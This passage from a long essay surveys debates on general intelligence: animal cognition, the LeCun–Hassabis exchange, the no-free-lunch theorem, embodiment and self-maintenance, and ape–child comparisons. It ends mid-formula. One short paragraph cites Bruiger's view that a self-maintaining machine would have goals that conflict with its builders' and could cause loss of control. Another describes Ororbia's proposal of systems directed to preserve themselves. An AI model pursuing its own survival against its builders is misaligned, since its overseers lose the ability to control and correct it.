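The psychologist Sara Shettleworth, who worked on birds that store food, championed an ecological approach to intelligence in other animals. Researchers first ask what an animal's way of life demands, rather than ranking species on a common test. They then predict which of its abilities should be unusually good, and compare the animal with close relatives that live differently. Dornhaus gives the example of sticklebacks, which are small fish. Those that live near lake bottoms are very good at finding their way by landmarks, but those in open water, where there are no reliable landmarks, never evolved the skill.

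The reed warbler shows how narrow an ability can be. Cuckoos lay their eggs in its nest, and the warbler can tell a cuckoo's egg from its own even when the difference is extremely subtle. But if a cuckoo chick hatches, the warbler feeds it, although it looks nothing like a warbler chick. To a human, recognising the chick seems far easier than recognising the egg. Dornhaus reports that the likely explanation is that warblers detect so many cuckoo eggs that they seldom face a cuckoo chick, so there has been little selection for recognising one. Learning might not help much either, because a warbler that learned what its young look like from its first brood would learn the wrong thing if that brood was a cuckoo.

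An example of one striking bird cannot show how abilities are related in general. Dornhaus says more broadly that having one cognitive skill is a poor guide to whether a species has others, but researchers who look for a general factor in test scores have statistical evidence both for and against it.

### Kelly, Desmond and Haslam, and Dornhaus on the ladder of minds

*The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, uses these ideas to criticize forecasts about AI. Kelly thinks that most forecasters picture intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, humans higher up and future machines above us. Biologists have given up the idea of an evolutionary ladder, since every species alive today, cockroaches included, comes from an unbroken line of some three billion years of successful reproduction. Kelly wants people to give up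 the ladder of intelligence too. He points out that nobody has any evidence for ranking an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. He also says that a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which may overstate squirrels' memory, but the nutcracker would serve equally well as an example.

Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" require a scale on which minds can be ranked, because without one there is no quantity of intelligence to grow exponentially.

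Kelly also argues that nobody can optimise everything at once. His example is the Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs passably and none very well. He notes that two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, and he expects the same of mental tasks.

Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* finds Kelly's case unconvincing, and the case does have a gap. Two students with different strengths may be impossible to rank, but a third who beats both in every subject is clearly ahead. So even if intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, a machine could still be better than people at every ability on the list. It could not be if Kelly is right about trade-offs between abilities, but the evidence on that since 2017 is mixed. On the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues adapted, GPT-5 was broader than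 the small, narrow minds that Kelly mostly expected, but its scores ranged from full marks to zero, which is the kind of uneven profile he would predict.

The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, suggest that intelligence is a label people apply to a mix of traits that helped their own ancestors. These traits arrived at very different times. Our last common ancestors with chimpanzees, about 7 million years ago, already used tools. Sharp stone tools followed about 3.4 million years ago, some kind of speech between 2 million and 500,000 years ago, and writing only in the past 10,000 years. Desmond and Haslam think that people who noticed when a neighbour had found a clever way to survive a leopard were more likely to survive one themselves. On their account, we therefore evolved to pay attention to surprising success, and we call it intelligence. This would explain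 why people stop using the word once they understand how an ant or a chess program works.

Desmond and Haslam call intelligence "a hominin-shaped heuristic", a rule of thumb for spotting valued traits in other people, and say that the search for AGI misses the point. That conclusion seems hasty, because most definitions of AGI openly take human abilities as the standard, and a machine could meet that standard whether or not it picks out a natural kind. Desmond and Haslam also say that language, planning, tool use and number skills develop together in children. Anyone who thinks these abilities have nothing in common still has to explain why.

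Dornhaus's view of aliens is more moderate. Learning, memory and tool use have evolved many times on Earth, so she expects them to be common wherever complex life exists. Human-like intelligence has appeared only once here, and she thinks it may be an accident of sexual selection, like the peacock's tail, which grew because it impressed mates. On this view, aliens will probably be smart without being "intelligent" in our sense. But Dornhaus also describes human abstract thought and flexibility as unmatched, and suggests they may come from more brain cells or connections of the ordinary kind. If so, humans have more of something than other animals do, and perhaps a machine could have more of it too.

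### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that his main example was chess, which he said humans "suck" at because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he thinks people believe their intelligence is general only because they cannot imagine most of the problems they would fail at. The magazine adds the common objection that people can be generalists without being the best at everything, especially compared with something like a calculator.

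Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he said that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program given enough time and memory, and Hassabis holds that such a system could in theory learn anything computable. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

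LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words, according to a news item on the trading platform Webull. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He conceded that the brain could in theory compute anything, but said it would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems.

In February, LeCun and three co-authors set out the full argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that beats him. In their view, people are very good at acquiring new skills, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to handle.

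Hassabis's point about Turing machines does not help him much. A laptop with enough memory could also run any program, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason, because running a program is much easier than finding the right one. His point about invention is better. No hunter-gatherer needed calculus or aircraft, so Goldfeder and colleagues need a way to define the evolved range without adding whatever people turn out to be able to learn. Echolocation, one of their examples of what humans cannot do well, doesn't show where that range ends.

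### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to mathematics. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns methods of searching for good solutions. If we average over every possible problem and count each one equally, no method does better than any other. In symbols,

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

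where $f$ is a problem, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are any two methods, $m$ is the number of different solutions they try and $d_m$ is the list of results they get.

Three closed boxes may each hold a coin or be empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. One person opens the boxes from left to right, another from right to left, and a third chooses each next box after seeing what was in the last. Each person finds a coin on the first try in four of the eight arrangements, on the second try in two, and on the third try in one. The remaining arrangement has no coins. A cleverer search order would not help, because opening one box gives no information about the others.

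Now suppose that coins tend to lie side by side in a long row of boxes. Someone who finds a coin and then checks the boxes next to it will do better than someone who checks boxes at random. The same method works for berries on a hillside and ore in rock, which also tend to cluster. A single method can therefore be good at many different problems if they have something in common.

The theorem gives weight to a huge number of problems that share no structure with one another. If we write a row of boxes as a string of ones and zeros, fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string. The rest have almost no pattern to learn. In the real world, objects usually stay where they are, nearby places tend to be alike and causes come before effects. A learner that assumes such things can do well at cooking, medicine and astronomy, and the only tradeoff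 is that it does badly in worlds of pure noise.

Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that nothing can beat every rival at everything, but this does not prevent a system from having the human range of abilities or a much wider one. They also use the theorem against definitions that cover every computable task, but it does not apply directly to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simple environments far more weight than complicated ones.

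Their second argument is that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task shrinks towards zero. This assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others, but learning to read plainly does. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share some structure, though it can also do harm when they compete for the same parts of a network. They give the example of AlphaFold, a system that did very well by concentrating on predicting the shapes of proteins. A specialist will probably often beat a generalist of the same size at the specialist's own task. This limits how good a broad system can be at each task, but the system may still be good enough to match people.

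### Klotz on whether general intelligence helps a species to survive

Klotz accepts that humans have broad and flexible intelligence but argues that it has not proved its value for survival. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while sharks have existed for over 400 million and horseshoe crabs for over 450 million, about 1,500 times as long as humans. He adds that palaeontologists do not find intelligence among the traits that helped animals survive mass extinctions. In his view, intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it, since humans can now destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

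The comparison with sharks is unfair because *Homo sapiens* is one species, while sharks are a large group of species, most of which have presumably died out. The figure for horseshoe crabs also covers several related genera. If we compare groups with groups, humans belong to the mammals, which survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, one of Klotz's test cases. Their survival does not show that intelligence helped, because, as Klotz says, those mammals were small insect-eaters with modest minds. We could instead count from the first sharp stone tools, which on Desmond and Haslam's date would make the human record about eleven times longer, but it would still be a single case.

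Klotz also picks out lineages that lasted, but trilobites had no general intelligence either, and they are extinct. His better evidence is a 2016 comparison by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, who found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. He also cites a 2007 finding that birds with relatively larger brains die less often in the wild. The two findings are compatible because, as Dornhaus explains, selection acts on the reproduction of individuals, so a trait can spread while it makes the whole species more fragile. She mentions sabre-toothed cats as a possible example of animals whose evolution led to their extinction. If that is right, intelligence is not the only trait that can endanger a species.

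Klotz acknowledges that 300,000 years is too short to judge, and that survival is only one kind of value. His argument concerns whether general intelligence is worth having, and therefore whether people should build machines that have it. It gives no reason to think they can't. He also needs general intelligence to be real enough to cause the dangers he describes, which is hard to reconcile with his view that intelligence is a judgement about behaviour in context rather than a property of the system.

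### How specialised parts can add up

The best reply to the whole case is that a system with enough specialised parts may be broadly competent. Tooby and Cosmides thought people are flexible because they have so many mechanisms. Kelly, borrowing a phrase from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, calls human minds "societies of minds" and expects engineers to build such societies too. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the brain as a system of systems and recommend combining specialist programs where a problem needs more than one. Some language models already work partly this way. A small part of the network routes each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, and the user sees only one model.

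But a collection of specialised abilities is not enough. The reed warbler can see very small differences between eggs, yet it does not apply a similar skill to the chick. People seem much better at putting an evolved ability to a new use, as they do when they read. This may depend on a general ability or on further specialised ones, such as language. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who also thinks there are many intelligences, looks for part of the explanation in childhood. Goldfeder and colleagues say that engineers should design the coordination between specialists rather than take it for granted. If they can, a machine might cover most of the range of human abilities even if no single part of it were general.

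## The case that intelligence depends on a living body

An animal's specialised abilities work together without an engineer to coordinate them, because they all serve one body. A hungry nutcracker uses its memory, eyesight and wings together, and if they fail it starves. Some philosophers, biologists and roboticists take this as a clue to what intelligence is. They argue that thinking grew out of keeping a body alive, and that a system with no body to look after will lack something that more training text cannot supply.

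Embodiment means that thinking depends on having a body that senses and acts in the world. People use the word to defend three different claims. The weakest is that a body makes some things easier to learn or do. A stronger claim is that nothing could have general intelligence without sensing and acting. The strongest is that only a living thing can be intelligent. A good enough robot would meet the requirement in the second claim but not the third.

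### Cognition as a way of coping with surroundings

In the 1990s the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with complexity in its environment. By complexity he means variety. If sugar is spread evenly through a pond, a bacterium gains nothing by detecting it, but if the sugar is patchy, a bacterium that can follow it will do better. The bees that Dornhaus describes fit this idea well, since the one that has to learn, the bumble bee, visits many kinds of flower.

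The neuroscientist Joe Paton takes a similar view in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a workshop report by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues on what AI and brain science can learn from each other. He thinks that intelligence evolved to control behaviour in complex, changing physical surroundings, and that those surroundings shaped every level of the brain. The biologist Bing Brunton adds in the same report that a brain gets almost all its input through the body's senses and can act only through muscles and other parts of the body.

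This is plausible as history, but it explains why cognition evolved, and a trait can work well outside the conditions that produced it. People read, for example, using abilities that evolved before writing existed. Surroundings can also be varied without being physical, as a large database or a computer's operating system is for a program. Someone could therefore accept Godfrey-Smith's thesis and still expect to find intelligence in software.

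### How a body makes thinking easier

Animals can often avoid a hard calculation because they are moving. A bird flying towards a branch can tell when it will arrive just from how fast the branch is growing in its view, without working out the distance and dividing it by its own speed. If the image is growing by 10% a second, the bird will arrive in about ten seconds, whatever the size of the branch. Fellous and colleagues include a statement by the vision researcher Cornelia Fermüller, who says that animals often act directly on such cues without building a three-dimensional model of the scene. She and her colleagues have shown that the cues can be enough for getting through an opening or jumping.

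Another contributor, the computer scientist Yiannis Aloimonos, points out that people can put a finger on any nearby object without knowing its distance in centimetres, because they know where it is in terms of the reach needed to touch it. His group has built robots that can go through a doorway or jump a gap without measuring its absolute size. Reflexes also leave the brain less to do, as when a leg adjusts itself after slipping. Robots with such reflexes have crossed rough ground without planning each step.

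Few people deny that bodies help in these ways, but the examples all involve moving through space, and it is less clear how a body helps with algebra. A machine may also get the same help from something other than a body. GPT-5, whose training involved no physical movement, got full marks in mathematics on the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues adapted.

### Brooks and the argument from evolutionary time

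In 1990, most AI researchers worked on chess, logic and language. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, thought they should have started with sensing and movement. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) based his argument on how long these abilities took to evolve. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago. If we squeeze the time since then into one year, the first animals with backbones appear in early November, *Homo sapiens* appears 45 minutes before midnight on the last day, and writing takes up the final 45 seconds. Nearly all of that time went into evolving organisms that could sense their surroundings, move about and survive. Brooks concluded that these abilities must be the hard part, and that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once an organism has them.

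Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, based a new approach to AI on two principles, situatedness and embodiment. A situated robot responds to what its sensors detect at that moment instead of to a description a programmer typed in. An embodied robot has a physical body, so its actions immediately change what it senses. His group built robots in layers. In one early machine, the lowest layer steered away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer linked the sensors fairly directly to the motors, and no part of the robot held a full map of the room.

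The main point of the argument from time is sound. Humans and chimpanzees separated only about 7 million years ago, which left little time for complex new systems to evolve from nothing, so human reasoning probably relies heavily on older ones. Terrence Sejnowski, who co-wrote *NeuroAI and Beyond*, thinks that language evolved through minor changes to the primate systems that control sensing and movement, together with a massive expansion of memory.

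But the time something took to evolve is a poor measure of how difficult it was. Life may have stayed single-celled for so long for chemical reasons that had little to do with sensing or moving. Reasoning may have come late because few animals would have benefited from it, not because it required better senses and movement first. The argument also implies that engineers will find language easy only after they have built capable bodies, but language models learned to write essays before anyone could sell a robot that tidies a house. Brooks could reply that the models rely on what people with bodies learned and wrote down. If so, a machine can get much of the benefit of a body without having one.

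Critics also doubted that the surroundings had to be physical. Oren Etzioni argued in *Intelligence without Robots*, a direct reply to Brooks, that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He proposed putting programs to work in real software environments such as operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and easier to repeat. Language models now work in much the same way, acting by editing files and running programs and sensing by reading the error messages, all without a physical body.

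According to a course sheet from MIT OpenCourseWare, Marvin Minsky thought building real robots was a tremendous waste of time because researchers could learn most or all of the same things from simulated creatures. Brooks distrusted simulated worlds because he thought introspection could too easily lead their designers astray. A simulated floor, for instance, is slippery only if somebody thought of making it slippery. That is a good reason to test a machine in the real world before trusting it there, but it does not show that a simulated creature could never be intelligent.

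### Moravec's paradox

In an observation often cited alongside Brooks, Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this by evolution. Humans have inherited about a billion years of improvements to their senses and movements, so they perceive and move without noticing how hard it is. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought it seemed hard only because people had not yet mastered it.

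In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested this properly. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and see whether the two ratings run in opposite directions. He thinks people believe they do because researchers talk about only half of the tasks:

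| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright a picture is, playing noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers find football interesting because people can play it, which proves it is possible, and web search interesting because it is useful. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, since there is nothing left to solve, or tasks on which neither makes any progress. Anyone who looks only at football and web search will see a strong opposition between human and machine abilities, even if the full set of tasks would not show one. The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* gives a similar explanation in its title. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something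 is by how easily examples come to mind.

The post also distinguishes the popular version of the paradox from what Moravec probably meant. The popular version is that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and Narayanan's criticism seems decisive against it. Moravec probably meant that reasoning needs very little computation and that perception and movement need a great deal. He had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which in the 1970s planned how to stack blocks. Narayanan points out that programs like this worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules. The language models that can reason about a much wider range of subjects need enormous amounts of computation, which counts against Moravec's claim.

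Narayanan also finds the evolutionary explanation dubious. He suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a system can learn without the older abilities underneath. This counts against Moravec, who thought reasoning was easy, but it is close to what supporters of embodiment believe. His other main example, computer vision, is less helpful to them. Researchers used to cite it as easy for people and hard for machines, until neural networks became dramatically better at recognising objects around 2012. Those networks learned from collections of pictures, without bodies to walk round the objects and pick them up.

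### Whether sensing and acting are necessary

Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They point out that the only agents everyone accepts as intelligent have bodies. They also see a continuous line from the complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees to more advanced human behaviour. They suggest that language models may already show what they call *simulated* general intelligence, and that embodiment may be the key to *actual* general intelligence.

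All known intelligent agents have living bodies, but this is weak evidence that intelligence requires one. They also all come from one planet, and few people would conclude that intelligence is impossible anywhere else. The contrast between simulated and actual intelligence also needs more support. Although a simulated storm produces no actual rain, a simulated proof of a theorem is an actual proof. To show that general intelligence is more like the storm, Fellous and colleagues would have to name something that a system with actual intelligence can do and a perfect simulation cannot.

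Their requirement is also milder than it sounds. They count a system as embodied if it acts for itself, has a persisting identity, and exchanges information with its surroundings through sensors and actuators, the parts that let it act. It should have a body with physical constraints, but they expressly allow both the body and the constraints to be simulated. Brunton and her collaborators, for example, are building a computer model of a fruit fly. They intend to connect a simulation of its nervous system, based on maps of the real connections, to a simulated body that obeys simulated physics. If such a fly counts as embodied, a program on an ordinary computer can have all the embodiment that general intelligence needs. The hypothesis does exclude a system that only takes in and produces text.

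Paton sharpens the objection to such systems by asking how a language model could ever understand the word "grasp" if it has never grasped anything. This is a difficulty for rich, practical understanding, but people learn a lot about things they cannot experience. Someone blind from birth can know, mostly from what others say, that strawberries and fire engines are similar in colour and that bananas are different. This suggests that a person can understand a word without having had the experience that seems most essential to its meaning. It does not show that words alone would be enough, because a blind person has other senses and a lifetime of acting in the world.

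Another contributor, the computer scientist Christopher Kanan, thinks the disagreement comes from using one name for two goals. One is a system that can answer almost any question and do most economically valuable work, and he expects that to come without human-like cognition. The other is a machine that learns continually from its own experience, imagines outcomes before acting and pursues its own goals. Kanan thinks the second kind will need some form of embodiment. He expects the first genuine examples by the mid-2030s and predicts they will not be language models.

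Dividing the goals in this way assumes that we can tell mental work from physical work, as Hendrycks and colleagues do when they leave physical skills out of their definition. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted in 2026 that cognitive and physical tasks can be separated. They are hard to separate when a nurse turning a patient in bed notices a wince or a stiff shoulder and changes her mind about what is wrong. It would be artificial to say which part of this was thinking. But other tasks, such as checking a proof, seem to need very little of the body. People who lose almost all movement can still do them well, although they first learned to think with a body that worked. Mitchell's doubt affects how much human work a bodiless system could take over, but it does not settle whether the system could be intelligent at the rest.

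### The argument from self-maintenance

None of this would satisfy someone who thinks that intelligence requires life. A robot senses and acts, but if its battery runs out, nothing is lost from the robot's point of view, because it does not have one. The biologist Francisco Varela developed this line of thought from the 1970s, at first with Humberto Maturana, and the philosopher Evan Thompson later extended it. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, draw on both and turn the idea into an argument about computers. In outline it runs:

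1. An organism continually makes and repairs itself, and it dies if it stops.
2. Events can therefore be good or bad for it, so it has at least one goal of its own, which is to stay alive.
3. Because it has goals, some features of its surroundings matter to it, and it can pick these out from everything else.
4. No program can do this fully, because a program works inside a description of the world that somebody else has supplied.

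A living cell shows what they mean by self-making. Proteins called enzymes speed up the chemical reactions that supply the cell with its parts, including new enzymes. A membrane, which the cell also makes, holds the enzymes together. Every part depends on others that the cell has made. Varela and Maturana called this *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while by melting and drawing up wax, but it does not make the wax or the wick. The self-copying programs in the experiment by Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues are not self-making either, since they run on a computer that people built and maintain.

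Engineers may still be able to build something that maintains itself. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), Jaeger says that formal systems can capture the circular organisation of life if their operations can rewrite their own rules. He grants that, at first sight, there is no reason why a simulation could not reproduce it all. He objects that present AI lacks this organisation, and that more parameters and data will not supply it. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (2021), Bruiger says that a machine might repair itself but its parts would probably not repair themselves, whereas an animal consists of cells that do. This is true of any robot likely to be built soon, but it is not obvious why self-repair at that smaller scale should matter for thinking.

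Jaeger and colleagues also hold that a system that cannot die, or at least suffer damage, has no reason to act. One reply is to give machines needs. A robot vacuum cleaner already returns to its dock when its battery is low. The computer scientist Alexander Ororbia, another contributor to *NeuroAI and Beyond*, wants to go much further with what he calls mortal computing. He would build systems whose software is inseparable from their hardware, and whose basic directives include preserving their own organisation in surroundings that could destroy them.

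Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the vacuum cleaner's goal comes from its manufacturer. But a bacterium did not choose its goals either. As they explain, it swims towards sugar because ancestors that did so left more descendants. Their better answer is that swimming towards sugar helps the bacterium maintain its own body, including its membrane and enzymes, while the dock gives the vacuum cleaner only electricity. This difference is real, though a machine of the kind Ororbia describes might narrow it.

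Treating survival as an organism's principal goal also raises a problem. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. Natural selection favours behaviour that leaves descendants, even when it kills the animal. People also care about chess or the feelings of strangers, which may do nothing for their survival. Jaeger and colleagues can allow for further goals, since they describe self-maintenance as only the lower bound of what is good for an organism. But if a living thing's goals can become so detached from keeping itself alive, it is harder to insist that a machine's goals would have to begin with self-maintenance.

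### Relevance and the limits of programs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem of relevance in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot sees the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before it moves. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, as it starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, stands still while it lists thousands of things to ignore.

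Jaeger and colleagues think that no program can solve the problem of determining what is relevant. A program works in a small world, such as chess, where someone has already decided what the objects, moves and goals are. Organisms live in a large world, with no complete list of what might matter. A stone may be an obstacle, a hammer or a hiding place, depending on the situation, and relevant things share no property that identifies them. Rules of thumb don't solve the problem, because choosing the right rule already requires knowing which features of the situation are relevant. A program could search for those features, but it would first have to determine where to search, which would take another search, and so on without end.

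A living brain would face just as serious a threat of endless searching if it had to start from nothing. Animals avoid it because evolution and experience have already inclined them to notice some things and ignore others. The bacterium responds to sugar without having to determine its relevance. Training may give a network similar inclinations. When a language model reads "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small", it has to take "it" to mean the suitcase. If the last word is "big", "it" means the trophy. The network learns during training how much weight to give each earlier word as it processes the text, without programmers listing the facts about trophies that matter here.

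Jaeger and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say that people still supply the frame indirectly when a program learns without explicit instructions. This is partly right, since people chose the training goal and wrote the text, mostly about what mattered to them. A language model may therefore owe its sense of relevance to living things. But where an ability came from does not settle how far it extends. It is more important to know how well the model picks out what matters in situations nobody has written about, and people can test that.

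Jaeger and colleagues rely on a comparison with Gödel's theorem and a conjecture by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen to rule out success altogether. Rosen held that a computation can never completely capture a system whose parts all produce one another. If he was right, every simulation of a cell leaves something out. This is hard to reconcile with what Jaeger granted a year earlier about systems that rewrite their own rules. It may also matter less than it seems, because a machine does not have to be a complete copy of an organism to be intelligent. A weather forecast can correctly predict tomorrow's rain while leaving out almost everything about the air. Jaeger and colleagues accept that programs can approximate parts of what organisms do, including how they pick out what is relevant, but they do not show how good the approximation can get.

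This claim about programs is the most disputed part of the argument. People who reject it can still accept that cells make themselves and that organisms have goals in a sense that laptops do not. They only have to believe that a system can be competent without having anything at stake. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without caring whether it won. Chess is a narrow domain, so this one case proves little about broader ones, but the range of tasks that machines do well without needing to survive has grown a great deal since. Bruiger would say that the intelligence in such cases belongs to the people who made the tool. He says that the flight of both birds and aeroplanes involves a creature's wish to get from one place to another, as well as aerodynamics. But an airliner takes its passengers where they wish to go without having any wish of its own.

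Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, reject the sharp boundary between living and non-living minds. They treat cognition as a matter of degree, a capacity to sense, process and act on information, and they place cells, brains, robots and combinations of people and AI on common maps. One example is a slime mould, a single giant cell with no neurons that can find an efficient path between food sources in a maze. Jaeger and colleagues would also accept the slime mould as a simple thinking creature. Solé and colleagues go further and include artificial systems. They say that the large empty regions on their map of simple cognition mark kinds that neither evolution nor engineers have produced so far, rather than impossible ones. Their case for including artificial systems depends largely on their definition, because a capacity to handle information does not require life unless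 someone adds that condition. But anyone who adds it has to explain which part of intelligence would be missing without it.

If Bruiger is right about what real autonomy requires, engineers may not want to provide it. A machine that had to maintain its own existence would have its own goals, which could conflict with those of the people who built it. He thinks trying to extend human control through complete automation could end in a loss of control. If engineers can build competent machines that don't have to maintain their own existence, they have a good reason to do so.

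The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses similar reasoning about living bodies to argue that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He treats intelligence as separate, so his view allows for a highly intelligent machine that feels nothing.

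## The case that human generality comes from childhood and culture

Chimpanzees feed, heal and die much as we do, so being alive cannot explain why people do algebra and chimpanzees do not. Some psychologists and anthropologists attribute the difference more to cultural learning than to a better brain. Cultural learning means acquiring skills and knowledge from others, so that these build up over generations. Human children seem unusually good at it, and a long childhood gives them time for it.

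This view can count for or against machine general intelligence. If people owe their generality to being raised by others, a program that never had a childhood may lack that generality. But if they owe it to what earlier generations worked out, much of that knowledge is written down, and language models have been trained on it.

### One set of tests for apes and children

Human brains are about three times as large as those of the great apes. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) asked in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* whether this makes people better at every kind of thinking or mainly at dealing with other people. If the advantage is general, young children should beat apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. If it is mainly social, children should, at some age before school has had much effect, be ahead only on social tasks.

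The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours spread over several days. Physical tasks included keeping track of a reward as its hiding place moved and judging which of two amounts was larger. Social tasks included copying a solution that a person had just demonstrated and working out what someone was trying to do. These are the percentages of correct responses:

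| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Following gaze and judging intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Tomasello and Moll (2010) take this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more computing power and general intelligence, since that should have put the children ahead in every area. Tomasello also worked on the original experiment.

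The averages combine tasks with different results. When a reward lay out of reach beside a stick, 74% of the chimpanzees used the stick, but only 23% of the children did. The children did better on the other three tasks about causes, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the special human skill may be broader than a social one, a general understanding of hidden causes that includes other people's thoughts. The social average also depends heavily on the task of learning from demonstrations, which had only three trials. Without that task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to about 20.

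The most common objection is that the tests suited the children. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) lists this experiment among nine in which the children and apes differed in more than species. The children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over, while the apes had to understand these signals from another species. The children were two years old, and the apes were between 3 and 21. Leavens and colleagues also describe an earlier pointing study in which the children did better than the apes on average, but two human-raised apes did about as well as the children.

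Herrmann and colleagues anticipated part of this. They report that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether the partner was a human or another ape. The apes were also bolder than the children with new people and objects, so shyness cannot explain their low scores. But an animal can be at ease with people and still have had little practice reading their gestures.

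An ape's early life may also affect its performance. Sanctuary apes have often lost their mothers, and Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, warn against treating the performance of traumatised or deprived apes as the upper limit for their species. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes chimpanzees that were deprived during their first two years. As adults, they were worse than a comparison group at adjusting when the rewarded choice changed, even though both groups had lived in the same place for the previous six years.

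What the equal physical scores mean is also somewhat unclear. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons scored largely the same on the tests as apes, which have much larger brains. If the tests barely separate a baboon from a chimpanzee, they might also miss a general advantage in a toddler. The experiment comparing toddlers with apes is good evidence that ordinary two-year-olds learn from people far better than sanctuary apes do. It is weaker evidence that the children have no general advantage, and it cannot show how much of their social advantage they inherited and how much they had already learned.

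### How culture could make people more capable

Researchers now largely agree that other apes have culture, according to Kalan and Tennie, and the debate has moved to what is special about human culture. Tomasello argues that it works like a ratchet. People copy an invention closely enough to keep it, someone improves it, and the next generation starts from the improved version. He thinks this depends on an evolved ability to share goals and attention with others, which also makes teaching possible. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* finds little evidence of explicit teaching in apes, whose adults mostly just tolerate youngsters watching from close by.

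The anthropologist Joseph Henrich emphasises how little individuals have to understand about the practices they inherit. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) he describes how people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, and leave part of it for two days before baking. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents the immediate illness, so an intelligent newcomer might well skip the other steps. Skipping them leads to slow poisoning that can take years to appear. People who faithfully copy their elders avoid it without knowing why.

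Henrich also has a mathematical model, from 2004, in which a group becomes more skilled although none of its members becomes cleverer. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but now and then one is better. The group's average skill $\bar z$ changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta(\gamma + \ln N)$$

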